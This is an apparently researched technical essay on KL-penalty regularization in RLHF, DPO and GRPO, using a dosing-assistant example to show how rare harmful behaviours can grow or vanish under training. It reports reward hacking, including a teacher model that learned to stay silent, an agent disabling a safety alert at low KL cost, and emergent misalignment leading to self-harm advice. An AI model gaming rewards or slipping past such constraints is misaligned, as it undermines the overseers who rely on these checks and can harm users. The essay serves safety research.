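Some developers may be using a penalty closer to the forward KL column than they realize. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) proves that GRPO's KL penalty only roughly approximates reverse KL. A true reverse KL penalty pulls a sampled response back with strength ln(π/π_ref), while GRPO's uses 1 − π_ref/π. If the assistant has gone from asking 2% of the time to asking 50%, the true penalty's strength is 3.2 and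 GRPO's is 0.96.

For a single choice, averaging the gradient of GRPO's version of the penalty over the policy's own samples gives the gradient of forward KL. The odds rule is therefore an idealization, and some widely used code optimizes a different objective. The average also hides a practical weakness, since a response that the policy has almost dropped rarely appears in the samples, which gives the penalty few chances to restore it.

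Researchers disagree about how much changing the divergence can help preserve variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that the field's focus on reverse KL has led it to overlook alternatives that could prevent a loss of variety. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards, both reverse and forward KL tend to define optimal policies concentrated on few responses. The formulas above are consistent with their result for equal rewards, since neither direction changes the reference's odds between equally rewarded responses.

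GX-Chen and colleagues propose fixing this by changing the rewards so that every high-reward kind of response gets substantial probability. In the dosing example, this would require a bonus of 0.39 for the kidney question. But the developer can add the bonus only after learning that the question is a good response.

### DPO and the pairs a reference gets wrong

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, in each of which a rater chose one and rejected the other. Its loss comes from solving the odds rule for the reward difference:

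Δr = β · (Δ_θ − Δ_ref)

For each pair, the DPO loss is −ln σ(β · (Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), Δ_θ is the log odds of the chosen response against the rejected one under the model in training, and Δ_ref is the same quantity under the reference. The loss therefore depends on how much more the model favors the chosen response than the reference does.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, examine what they call pessimistic pairs, on which the reference model prefers the rejected response. In their example, β is 1, and the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is −3 under the reference (Δ_ref) and has risen to −1 under the model being trained (Δ_θ). When the model produces one of the two responses, it still produces the rejected one 73% of the time. But DPO weights the pair by only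 σ(−2), about 0.119, because the model already prefers the rejected response much less strongly than the reference does. Without the reference, the weight would be 0.73. Yuan and colleagues call this early drop in weight *premature satisfaction*.

The effect requires larger margins at the smaller values of β that developers commonly use. At β = 0.1, the same example has a weight of 0.45, close to the 0.5 at which every pair starts. But the log odds between two long responses can reach tens of nats, and a pair whose log odds have moved from −30 to −10 again has a weight of 0.119.

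A better reference reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3-8B as references on UltraFeedback, a data set with about 61,000 training pairs. Even the best version assigned a higher probability to the rejected response in roughly 45% of pairs. These pairs don't necessarily reveal faults in the model, because a response can be less probable simply because it is longer. DPO still gives them less weight.

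The proposed fix, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). HyPO is the same as DPO when the reference ranks a pair the way the rater did, and it treats the reference as neutral otherwise. With the same starting model and settings, the model trained with HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO. HyPO's answers also won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with DPO's, and training took about as long.

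The paper's larger headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, also reflects two additions, a stronger reference and an extra margin that the model has to meet. With both additions, the method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points on AlpacaEval across the two Llama models. Without them, it led by 4.7 points, so the one-line change accounts for about half of the lead. An older GPT-4 model judged which general answers were better, so these results don't measure safety.

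Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* when the reference outweighs the raters. If Δ_ref is at or below −Δr/β, even ideal RLHF leaves the response people prefer no more likely than the one they reject. With β = 0.1 and 55% of raters preferring the kidney question, its log odds rise from −3.9 to −1.9, so it is still less likely than the alternative.

They conclude that DPO and RLHF therefore have different objectives. This doesn't follow when comparisons are unlimited, because DPO's loss is then lowest at exactly the odds the RLHF formula gives. Their argument about the course of training is sounder. As DPO improves on a bad reference, its gradient weakens, and real training may stop before the model reaches those odds. Their method adds a constraint that the model should prefer the responses people prefer.

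The next table shows the results three methods would reach in the dosing example with unlimited comparisons and β = 0.1. HyPO here means only the one-line change.

| Raters who prefer asking | DPO | HyPO | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 55% | 13% | 57% | 88% |
| 62% | 75% | 97% | 99% |

The top row shows what each method does when there is no evidence favoring either response. DPO keeps the old habit, and a method without a reference treats both responses as equally good. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a similar example where a teacher chooses between two actions 90% and 10% of the time. If the comparisons favor neither action, training without a reference flattens this to 50% each, while training relative to a reference reproduces the reference's proportions. Neither result is based on knowing which action is better.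 If B were a dangerous answer that raters could not distinguish from a good one, the developer would want DPO's result.

HyPO therefore suits data whose labels are more trustworthy than the reference model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the error when a label is wrong and the reference is right. This could easily happen if the reference is a careful dosing assistant that already asks about kidneys, but its raters see only the chat and reward quick answers. None of these methods can teach a model to ask about kidneys if no chosen response does so.

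### Why training without a penalty still inherits

Developers who want to optimize only the reward can set β to zero, and many now do. Lambert reports that developers often dropped the penalty when training reasoning models on automatically checked answers, since these checks are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. GLM-5 and the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty to a reference. In tests for TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has β = 0. However, the open-instruct code uses a fixed β of 0.05, and ProRL keeps a penalty but periodically replaces the reference.

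Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning keeps the new model close to the earlier one, because training starts from the earlier model and uses responses that the new model generates itself. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. The experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model trained to pick up a can. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier abilities.

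A small image experiment illustrates the reason. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to indicate whether it was even or odd by naming a digit. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct. Supervised training pushed the network toward the mix of correct labels in the examples, while reinforcement learning allowed any correct label, and the network stayed closer to the ones it already tended to produce.

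Shenfeld and colleagues prove an idealized version of this result. If a model generates responses and keeps only the successful ones, the resulting distribution is the closest to the original, in reverse KL, of all distributions that always succeed. Filtering only removes failures, so any two successful responses keep their original odds relative to each other. A reward that counts both the prompt dose and the kidney question as successes would leave their odds at 49 to 1, as the odds rule does when their scores are equal.

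They compared four algorithms on the science task to find out which feature of the training mattered. Two learned from the model's own responses and two from fixed data, and one of each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both algorithms that used the model's own responses stayed closer to the starting model, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. Lambert describes the same effect in a model with several distinct clusters of behavior. Reinforcement learning can move one cluster toward the reward without disturbing the others, while supervised training takes probability away from them to cover its examples.

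Shenfeld and colleagues treat staying close to the original model as an advantage because their benchmarks measured useful knowledge. They did not test whether old faults also survive, but nothing in the mechanism would preserve only the skills when neither skills nor faults affect the reward. They also leave open how the effect works in frontier models.

The model's own samples also limit what it can discover. If the dosing assistant generates 16 responses to a prompt and each has a 2% chance of asking about kidneys, about 28% of batches will contain the question. The other 72% carry no direct information about whether asking is better. If the chance were only 0.1%, about 1.6% of batches would contain the question.

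When the question appears and the reward favors it, learning can be fast. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If only one of 16 responses asks the question, and only that one earns a reward of 1, it gets a weight of about 3.9, while each of the others gets −0.26. Without a KL penalty, nothing holds the rate of asking near 2%. Setting β to zero therefore helps with faults that the reward can detect and the model sometimes avoids, but not with faults that the reward misses.

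Maximizing expected reward can even make an omission worse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this objective itself drives policies toward a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty merely opposes the pressure. A simplified model with one adjustable number per response shows how an omission can get worse. Suppose the assistant immediately gives a dose 88.2% of the time, asks 1.8% of the time, and gives a useless answer the remaining 10%. The reward is 1 for each of the first two responses and 0 for the useless answer.

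Each step of plain policy-gradient training raises a rewarded response's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the logit for giving a dose immediately rises 49 times as much as the logit for asking the question. By the time useless answers have fallen to 1%, every score has improved, but the odds of giving a dose rather than asking have grown from 49 to 1 to about 160 to 1, and the assistant asks only 0.6% of the time.

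The KL penalty doesn't reliably protect a good minority behavior. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on a mathematics test peaked, made that version the reference, and continued training with different values of β, the penalty's coefficient. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the score eventually fell. With β at 1, it remained stable but stopped improving. Larger values sharply reduced reverse KL but had much less effect on forward KL, which suggests that the policy was dropping some of the reference's solutions while staying among responses to which the reference gave high probability.

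With the KL coefficient of 0.001 that Huang and colleagues cite for DeepSeek-R1, the odds rule implies that a good habit can nearly disappear if it scores slightly lower. A reward disadvantage of 0.005 would cut the frequency of the kidney question from 2% to about 0.014%. Their method adds a correct response from the reference model to each group of samples, so that the model being trained keeps training on solutions it might otherwise lose. A developer could use this method to preserve the kidney question only if the check counted it as correct and the reference model produced it often enough to sample.

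### Combining several reference models

If the current model rarely asks about kidneys, a developer could add a second reference that does. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* derives the optimum for a weighted sum of penalties, one per reference. Before the reward has any effect, two references with weights α and 1 − α combine as follows:

reverse KL: π_ref,1(y|x)^α · π_ref,2(y|x)^(1−α), rescaled to add up to one

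forward KL: α · π_ref,1(y|x) + (1 − α) · π_ref,2(y|x)

Reverse KL combines the reference models into a geometric mixture, while forward KL combines them into an arithmetic one. Suppose one reference model asks about kidneys with probability 0.001, the other with probability 0.5, and both have equal weight. The probability of asking is then roughly 3% in the geometric mixture and 25% in the arithmetic mixture. If asking earns 0.2 more reward than not asking and β = 0.1, the trained model would ask roughly 19% of the time under reverse KL and 68% under forward KL.

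Under reverse KL, a single reference can nearly rule out an action by giving it a very low probability. If that probability is exactly zero, the action is ruled out completely, whatever probability the other references give it. Giving the better model 90% of the weight raises the action's probability in the geometric mixture to only about 33%, still well below that model's own 50%.

The veto is useful when the rare action is dangerous. If one reference model recommends a harmful dose 20% of the time and the other 0.01%, the geometric mixture recommends it about 0.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the arithmetic mixture. A developer has reason to choose reverse KL if the main worry is that one reference has picked up a harmful habit, and forward KL if the main worry is that one lacks a necessary behavior. A dosing assistant may well have both problems, and the same set of weights applies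 to both.

The choice of mixture also affects how much the developer can learn from a limited number of comparisons. The paper's guarantees assume a limit on how many times more likely a response can be under the new policy than under the combined reference, and for a given amount of data, they weaken as that limit rises. A policy that always asks is about 33 times as likely to ask as the geometric mixture, but 4 times as likely as the arithmetic mixture.

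The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how real models would combine. But its formulas show that extra references help only if their omissions differ. Two models that each ask a question 2% of the time give a mixture that asks 2% of the time under either kind of KL. Before spending compute on a second reference during training, a developer should check that it asks the questions the current model misses.

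## How far a KL limit guards against rare and unfamiliar behavior

A second reference model can supply behavior that the first one lacks. More often, developers want harmful responses that the reference almost never gives to stay almost as rare after training. A KL limit protects against these responses less than one might expect, because making a response common adds only slightly more KL divergence when the response starts out much rarer.

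### The rare-event bound

Suppose the dosing assistant recommends a lethal overdose in one conversation out of a million. To find how common that answer could become within a given KL limit, sort all possible responses into two groups, overdoses and everything else. Grouping outcomes can never increase the KL divergence between two policies (the *data processing inequality*). So if the reference gives an overdose with probability ε and the new policy does so with probability p,

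KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ p · ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)]

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same inequality for the chance of solving a mathematics problem. A policy can reach the bound by multiplying the probabilities of all overdose responses by one factor and reducing those of all other responses by another. If ε is one in a million, a limit of 1 nat allows the assistant to recommend an overdose in about 9.5% of conversations, and a limit of 10 nats allows it in about 76%. At 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, the assistant could recommend an overdose every time.

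A slightly looser version of the bound makes the reason easier to see:

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/ε)

The overdose rate that a KL limit allows depends only logarithmically on the old assistant's rate. If the old assistant had recommended overdoses a thousand times less often, in one conversation out of a billion, a limit of 1 nat would still let the new assistant recommend them in 5.9% of conversations. At the old assistant's actual rate of one in a million, the developer would need a limit of about 0.0004 nats to keep overdose recommendations below one conversation in 10,000. That limit would also keep the rate of the kidney question from rising above about 2.4%.

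Developers usually average the KL divergence over many prompts, which can hide a large change on a small group of them. If 0.5% of conversations are about a particular drug, recommending an overdose in every one of them adds only about 0.07 nats to the average.

These worst cases arise only if the reward favors overdoses. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the odds rule implies that an overdose would need a reward about 1.4 higher than the alternatives to become as likely as they are. If the reward disfavors overdoses, they become rarer but never disappear. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that making them rarer still lowers the score on the penalized objective. Only a reference probability of exactly zero prevents them completely, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that correct answers with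 zero reference probability are ruled out too.

The bound is most worrying when a rare response can earn an enormous reward by mistake. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards with *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² under the reference, so that a reward above 10,000 has a chance of one in 100 million. A policy that raises this chance to one in 1,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.01 nats. A policy can get the same gain with less than 0.0002 nats by making rewards above a million more likely instead. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy tails, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference, while being no more useful than it.

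The two open reward models the researchers tested appeared to have light tails, and a developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward. The researchers also prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to ever more useful policies if the reward's errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, but they doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

### Quantilization

A KL limit restricts the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so a few responses can still have huge ratios. *Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restricts every ratio. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. The system ranks the reference policy's possible actions by estimated reward and keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction q of that policy's probability. It then samples from those actions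 in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy.

Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With q = 0.1, the one-in-a-million overdose can rise to at most one in 100,000. That quantilizer is 2.3 nats from the reference, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats would allow overdoses in about 20% of conversations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, whereas an optimizer with a flawed idea of a good apple might find the rotten one.

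The *chi-squared divergence*, Σ π(x)²/π_ref(x) − 1, falls between these two and averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends it for cases where the reward correlates with the designer's real goal only on the reference's usual behavior. The next table compares the three limits at equal strength, meaning that each is set to the exact value a quantilizer with q = 0.37 reaches.

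| Limit | A one-in-a-million overdose can rise to | The kidney question can rise from 2% to |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 9.5% | 43% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1.72 | 0.13% | 20% |
| Quantilization with q = 0.37 | 0.00027% | 5.4% |

The stricter limits protect much better against rare harm, but they also restrict rare good actions much more. None of them helps with harm that is already common. Taylor showed that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. The current assistant gives the wrong dose to about 137 patients in a thousand, so with q = 0.1 the upper bound is about 1,370 in a thousand, which rules nothing out.

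In Carey's analysis, quantilization gives the best guarantee when the reward overrates actions but doesn't underrate them by much. If there is no limit on how much the reward can underrate an action, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. This matters for omissions because a reward for prompt answers badly underrates the kidney question, so a quantilizer may discard the question along with the slow, useless answers.

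Carey built approximate quantilizers by imitating the top-scoring demonstrations in three simulated games with deliberately flawed rewards. The quantilizers got better true scores than reinforcement learning in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping-robot game, at q = 0.01. In video pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied, they scored somewhat worse than imitation.

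The cap also weakens when a system makes many decisions. With q = 0.1 at each of six steps, a sequence of actions can become a million times as likely. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions over many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the computation need not be much harder than ordinary optimization. Lost performance may be a larger obstacle. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that systems that optimize less strongly would lose too much capability for this to be a worthwhile safeguard.

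### When the reference only predicts a trusted person

So far, the reference's probability of an overdose has been a known number. Cohen and colleagues argue that a reference trained on human behavior can have a much higher probability of an overdose than the people it learned from.

Their argument begins with the fact that such a reference only predicts what a trusted person would do. Where it has little data, a good predictor has to allow for actions the person might never take. For example, a careful doctor might never guess at the dose of a newly approved drug, but a model trained without examples of doctors handling that drug can't rule guessing out and should give it some probability. This does little damage when the model merely imitates, because it rarely guesses. But if guessing increases the reward, optimization can make it much more likely, and the KL penalty will treat the guess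 as something the doctor might have done.

A small KL divergence from the predictor therefore doesn't imply a small one from the person. Suppose the doctor never guesses, while the predictor and the new policy both guess with probability 0.01. The forward KL from doctor to predictor, which behavior cloning minimizes, is only 0.01 nats, and the new policy's KL divergence from the predictor is zero. But its KL divergence from the doctor is infinite. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, doesn't obey the *triangle inequality*, which says that two short steps can't add up to a long one.

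Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor, ξ, that considers every computable account of the person's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, U the utility function that the optimizer pursues, and x the history so far. There is a constant d such that whenever an event E happens for the first time, then for any value v below the best achievable one, some policy π satisfies

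V(π) > v and KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(x))] / ln 2

Here V(π) is the utility that the predictor expects from π. In words, once something new and easy to describe has happened, a policy can pursue its reward almost perfectly while adding only a limited amount of KL divergence, however safe the demonstrator was. That limit applies to the total over the rest of the system's life, no matter how long it runs.

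The proof pairs each program that models the person with another that behaves identically until E happens and like the optimizer afterward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times the first's. Since E has never happened before, no data could have lowered that ratio. With Δ = 20, the ratio is at least about one in a million, and switching to the optimizer's behavior adds at most 13.9 nats to the KL divergence.

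More data helps very little. The simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their practical analogy is self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

The theorem is more useful for explaining a mechanism than for calculating numbers, because no real system is an ideal predictor of this kind. Cohen and colleagues call d small, about as much code as a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions require, but in an ordinary programming language that would be at least several hundred bits. A limit of 10 nats (about 14 bits) for a single conversation would be too small to allow for that. If a thousand conversations formed one continuous history, however, 10 nats in each would total about 14,000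 bits, which would easily be enough.

Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to some alternatives. If the designer instead limits *total variation distance*, which measures how much probability has moved, only actions that are optimal for the flawed reward become more likely. This happens even if the reference matches the trusted person perfectly.

### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the mechanism appears in a real model by training a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The Mixtral-8x7B base model, without further training, played the student and also served as the reference. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Conversations ended at 256 tokens. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune, so the researchers built a policy whose total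 KL divergence from the reference could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Under a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing either. It also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence came at the start. After a few empty turns, the reference policy gave further empty turns a higher probability, so staying silent added almost no divergence. Under a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did the same, but less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's teaching better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 88.7% of those with the 20-nat version.

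By the rare-event bound, a KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that the teacher kept responding with silence in even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from the human data than from the model of that data, as their argument predicts. But they did not measure how often such conversations occur.

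Surprisingly, when the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the total KL budget, empty responses stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. The KL divergence per token fell, even though the behavior moved at least as far from the original. A developer who tracks only KL per token could mistake the lower figure for an improvement.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. The base model is old, and a silent teacher is unhelpful but not dangerous. The silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behavior tends to be simple. It also doesn't separate uncertainty about people from a language model's general tendency to continue patterns already in the text. For a developer,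 the two have the same effect, because with either one, continuing a strange behavior adds little KL divergence once it has started.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a reference based on the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of models of the trusted demonstrator that fit the evidence well enough and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. So an action gets probability only if every model in the set gives it some. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

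Take two plausible models of a doctor:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the standard dose | 90% | 59% | 59% |
| Ask about kidney function | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Guess at an unfamiliar dose | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask the doctor for help | – | – | 31% |

If the set contains the true description of the doctor, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the doctor would. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the doctor, even though KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

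The setting α controls how readily the imitator drops a model from the set. The true model stays in with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. Lowering α makes the imitator safer but increases how often it requests help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of its probabilities of requesting help have a finite expected sum, so requests must become rarer over time. But with two actions, an initial weight of one half on the true model and a 1% risk of dropping it, the bound would permit a request at every one of the first 960 million steps.

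Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's toy example went much better. An imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the employee it was replacing. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or in roughly 4% of the cases that needed a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs. But the set was built to include the true model, which they acknowledge is often infeasible for a real person.

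Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set, but they hesitate to endorse this where errors could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The method also needs a person available to answer, and it may limit a system that could safely outperform people.

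*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can make irreparable mistakes and cannot start over. The agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen. Over time, its average performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations and that the agent can measure similarity. Progress may be very slow. If situations vary along ten dimensions, halving the bound on the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor takes about four million times as many steps.

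In both methods, the system asks for help when it is unsure what the person would do, not when it is unsure whether the person is right. If every plausible model of the doctor skips the kidney question, the imitator will skip it too, without asking for help. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Kosoy, that can outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. These conditions exclude doctors who give harmful doses, because that is unsafe, and doctors who never ask about kidneys, because they never take the best action.

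### KL as a defense against emergent misalignment

The bounds describe what an optimizer could do if it used all of its allowed KL divergence to cause harm. Much unwanted behavior is instead a side effect of training on something else, and a KL penalty can work well against that. In *emergent misalignment*, for example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. It might suggest self-harm to someone who asks for everyday advice.

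Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without a KL penalty toward the original model. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automated judge found misaligned. Before fine-tuning, the model gave such answers to 0.08% of the general questions.

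| Fine-tuning data | General questions: no penalty → KL penalty | Same subject as the data: no penalty → KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty cut misalignment on general questions by at least 90% in every case, but it was much weaker where the training data directly rewarded bad answers. More than a third of the medical answers were still misaligned, compared with 0.2% before fine-tuning. This fits the rare-event bound, since a penalty can easily outweigh a side effect that barely helps the model fit its data, but is less able to suppress behavior that the data reward. Kaczér and colleagues ran each setting once and used only 24 general questions, so small differences mean little. However, the overall effect is large, and a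 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

The KL penalty limited useful learning much more on some tasks than on others. In one test, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three swapped versions from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 44.6% compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. On school mathematics with reinforcement learning, it reduced accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%.

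Learning the swapped symbols is like learning a necessary new habit, because the model has to stop doing something it does almost every time. A developer who trains a dosing assistant with the same KL penalty should therefore check separately that the assistant can still learn to ask about a patient's kidneys.

The protection can also disappear once developers remove the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spreads after only a little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues also found that general misalignment requires a smaller change to the model's parameters than misalignment in one narrow area, and is more stable. That would explain why the protection is fragile, since the penalty holds the model in a state that ordinary training tends to move it out of. Developers who let customers fine-tune a model would need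 to keep the penalty in every later round of training and repeat the safety tests after each one.

### Plans and wording

Contributors to AI safety forums disagree about whether a KL penalty constrains a model's goals or only its writing style. Some regard the penalty as a smoother form of quantilization, which developers adopted by accident when they added the penalty to keep the text from becoming garbled. Others say that it mainly keeps sentences natural, and that a model can still write fluent reasoning that leads it to cheat.

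The rare-event bound supports part of each view. The penalty applies to whole responses, so it restrains plans, but how strongly it restrains a plan depends on the plan's total probability across all the ways of wording it. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that a reward model overrated. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama 2-Chat that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by about 0.02. With the same divergence, a model could nearly always follow a plan that the reference follows once in a million responses. A KL penalty therefore protects very well against gibberish, but much less well against a bad idea that the reference can express in many natural ways.

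An agent that takes many actions can carry out a plan with even less KL divergence per action. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices during a task, and at one of them the reference would disable a safety alert with probability 0.001. Disabling it every time adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence over the whole task, an average of 0.007 nats per choice. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest penalizing changes from the reference in the situations an agent reaches as well as in its actions. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood sugar management, and in RLHF, this led to better performance on the true goal than the usual penalty on actions. The method requires training another model to estimate how far those situations have shifted.

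The choice of reference model matters as much as the choice of measure. Some developers replace the reference with the latest model after each round of training. If each round has a limit of 1 nat, the probability of the one-in-a-million overdose can rise to 9.5% in the first round, 68% in the second and 100% in the third. The final model is then 13.8 nats from the original, even though every round stayed within its limit. A developer who updates the reference should keep the original model and measure the total KL divergence from it after every round.

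## Training a new model on the outputs of earlier ones

AI companies usually train several successors to a model. A model that passes its tests often becomes the reference for the next one, and some of its answers go into the next training set. A fault can therefore spread over many rounds of training, so even a very slight preference in the reward can matter.

### The odds rule over several rounds

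Suppose that each round of RLHF starts from the last round's model, uses that model as its reference, and reaches its optimum. If the reward model stays the same, every round multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δr/β), so

odds after n rounds = original odds · exp(n · Δr/β)

If a habit doesn't affect the reward, the exponent is zero, and a habit that appears in 1% of responses stays at 1% through any number of rounds. If Δr/β is 0.5, it reaches about 11% after five rounds, 60% after ten and more than 99% after twenty. With β = 0.1, this ratio means only 51% of raters prefer the habit. The first round raises the habit's frequency from 1% to 1.6%, an increase that a test with a few hundred samples would probably miss.

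Rare good behavior can disappear in the same way. If the kidney question scores 0.05 lower than an immediate answer, five rounds with β = 0.1 cut its frequency from 2% to 0.17%.

The formula also shows that n rounds at a given β produce the same policy as one round at β/n against the first reference. Five rounds at 0.1 therefore constrain the model to stay near the original only as strongly as one round at 0.02.

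Many small steps in the same direction can move a policy much further than the sum of their KL divergences suggests. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, give a simple example from robotics. Their robots use a pretrained model that turns random noise into movements, and training changes only the noise. Let the original noise follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let every training step move the mean by v. Then

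KL(after step k+1 ‖ after step k) = v²/2

KL(after step K ‖ original) = K²v²/2

With v = 0.2, the KL divergence between each policy and the one before it is 0.02 nats, which adds up to 1 nat over fifty steps. But the final policy is 50 nats from the original, because the KL divergence here grows with the square of the distance. If the fifty steps went in random, independent directions, they would largely cancel, and the expected divergence from the original would be 1 nat. A reward with a constant flaw is dangerous because it moves the policy in the same direction at every step.

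The robotics researchers present this as an illustration and don't claim that any particular algorithm drifts at this rate. Their experiments suggest that distance from a fixed starting point matters. In simulation, removing a fixed limit on the noise cut the best success rate of one training algorithm from 93.4% to 32.0% with one robot model, and from 66.6% to 56.6% with another. On a real robot, the same algorithm pushed some of the noise close to its limit, and the arm hit the table. The researchers point out that even a fixed limit doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions.

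### Resetting the reference during training

Developers also replace the reference within a single long training run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the KL penalty can dominate the training objective, and the updates shrink. Periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and restarting the optimizer lets the model keep improving. The penalty still discourages sudden drift and overfitting to errors in the reward, but only relative to the latest snapshot.

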